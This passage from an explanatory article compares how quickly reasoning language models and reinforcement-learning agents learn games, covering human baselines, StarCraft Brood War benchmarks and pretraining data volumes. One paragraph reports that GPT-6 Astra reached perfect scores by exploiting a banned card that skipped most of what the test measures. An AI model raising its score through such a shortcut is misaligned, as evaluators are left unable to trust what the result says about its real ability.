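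For a human baseline, Epoch AI recruited 15 people through its staff's personal and professional contacts, and 13 stayed in the study. They played a text version of the game in July and August for $30 an hour, with up to ten playthroughs each and bonuses for high scores. The best participant completed all 21 objectives. Since GPT-6 Astra came out, leading models have on average scored above the median participant and have occasionally matched the best. Some participants had played the game before, so the median does not describe complete beginners.

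Nobody can compare people's and models' rates of learning exactly, either. Epoch AI can start a model afresh and tell it to try to score immediately, but it can't make people forget what they've learned, so it compares their first two playthroughs with their last two. People's scores in the first two may be low because those playthroughs didn't count.

The banned card shows how a score can rise without much general skill. Epoch AI reported on 7 October that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting this card, which let a player avoid most of the travel and damage problems that the test is meant to measure. The best human player had found the same trick, so it was a real discovery, but Epoch AI learned little from it about whether the model could play the rest of the game.

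### StarCraft against the clock

Reasoning models have also played StarCraft: Brood War, the predecessor of StarCraft II. Swerdlow's *Brood War Bench* ran 171 matches between coding agents, enough for 19 systems to meet each other once. GPT-6 Astra won all 18 of its games at a high reasoning setting, but Swerdlow judged that no model played above beginner level. He thinks that a beginner with a simple early attack would have won every game, though he did not test this with human opponents.

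The game keeps running while a model reasons. Older models in particular played as if it were turn-based, and their opponents destroyed them while they were thinking. One agent could stall another by sending a single worker into its base, because the defender spent dozens of seconds deciding how to respond. In one game, Grok 4.6 issued six batches of commands in 43 minutes and never built a fighting unit. The undefeated version of Astra averaged 12.6 actions a minute, compared with about 160 for AlphaStar, which took a step every 0.37 seconds.

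Coordination was a problem as well as speed. Some systems split the work among several copies of the model, one for the economy, one for production and one for the army. The copies shared little information, so the copy controlling the army sent each new soldier into battle alone while the others were planning a larger force. When Swerdlow helped direct the agents, they planned and coordinated their attacks much better.

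The models' pretraining data presumably included a lot of writing about StarCraft. They had the general knowledge that a player should build up an army before attacking, but did not reliably act on it. AlphaStar had no general knowledge from text, but it had practised enough to make good decisions almost at once. A reasoning model can need very little experience of a game but still take too long over each move.

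### What replaced the practice

*Reason to Play* and ARC-AGI-3 strongly support the view that deep RL agents learn new games slowly because they know so little beforehand. The reasoning models had no list of possible rules like EMPA's, and their weights didn't change during play, yet they found the rules in about as many steps as people did. So prior knowledge can replace practice even if nobody hand-codes it.

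Knowledge from text is not enough, however. A model also has to use that knowledge to guess the rules, test those guesses and remember the results. When Botos and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning and removed it from the record of the game, DeepSeek V3.2 fell from completing 65% of levels to 18%, and the largest Qwen model from 55% to 19%. Llama 3.1, which did badly in similar games used by Colas and colleagues, had not been trained to reason at length.

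These tests mostly measure how fast a learner becomes competent. None of them shows a model reaching champion level at Go, StarCraft II or Dota 2 by learning within a session. Working out the rules quickly would hardly help in Go, since AlphaGo Zero had them from the start. The gains on EBR-bench are the best sign so far that models can also improve at strategy through play, but they are recent and fairly small.

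### How to count pretraining

Pretraining itself involves a vast amount of experience. DeepSeek trained V3, from which V3.2 descends, on 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need 84,000 years to read them, nearly twice the 45,000 years of Dota 2 that OpenAI Five played. By a common estimate, a child has met at most 100 million words by the age of 13, about 110,000 times fewer than DeepSeek's model.

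Hours of reading differ from hours of play, and very little of the text is about games. A child also learns from seeing, touching and moving, which a word count leaves out, and some of the child's knowledge may come from evolution. Even so, the comparison makes it hard to argue that language models are efficient learners when all their training is counted.

An estimate of how much play a finished model needs in its next game should exclude pretraining, just as the timing of a person's first game of Frostbite excludes their childhood. But an assessment of whether the whole method of learning is efficient has to include pretraining, along with the reinforcement learning on mathematics and code.

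Pretraining also happens only once. DQN practised each Atari game for 924 hours, so 740 million hours of reading equal its practice on about 800,000 games. A model used only to learn Atari games would have to learn about that many before pretraining reduced the total experience needed. But people use the same model to write programs, translate and answer questions, so only a small part of its reading should count as experience spent on learning games.
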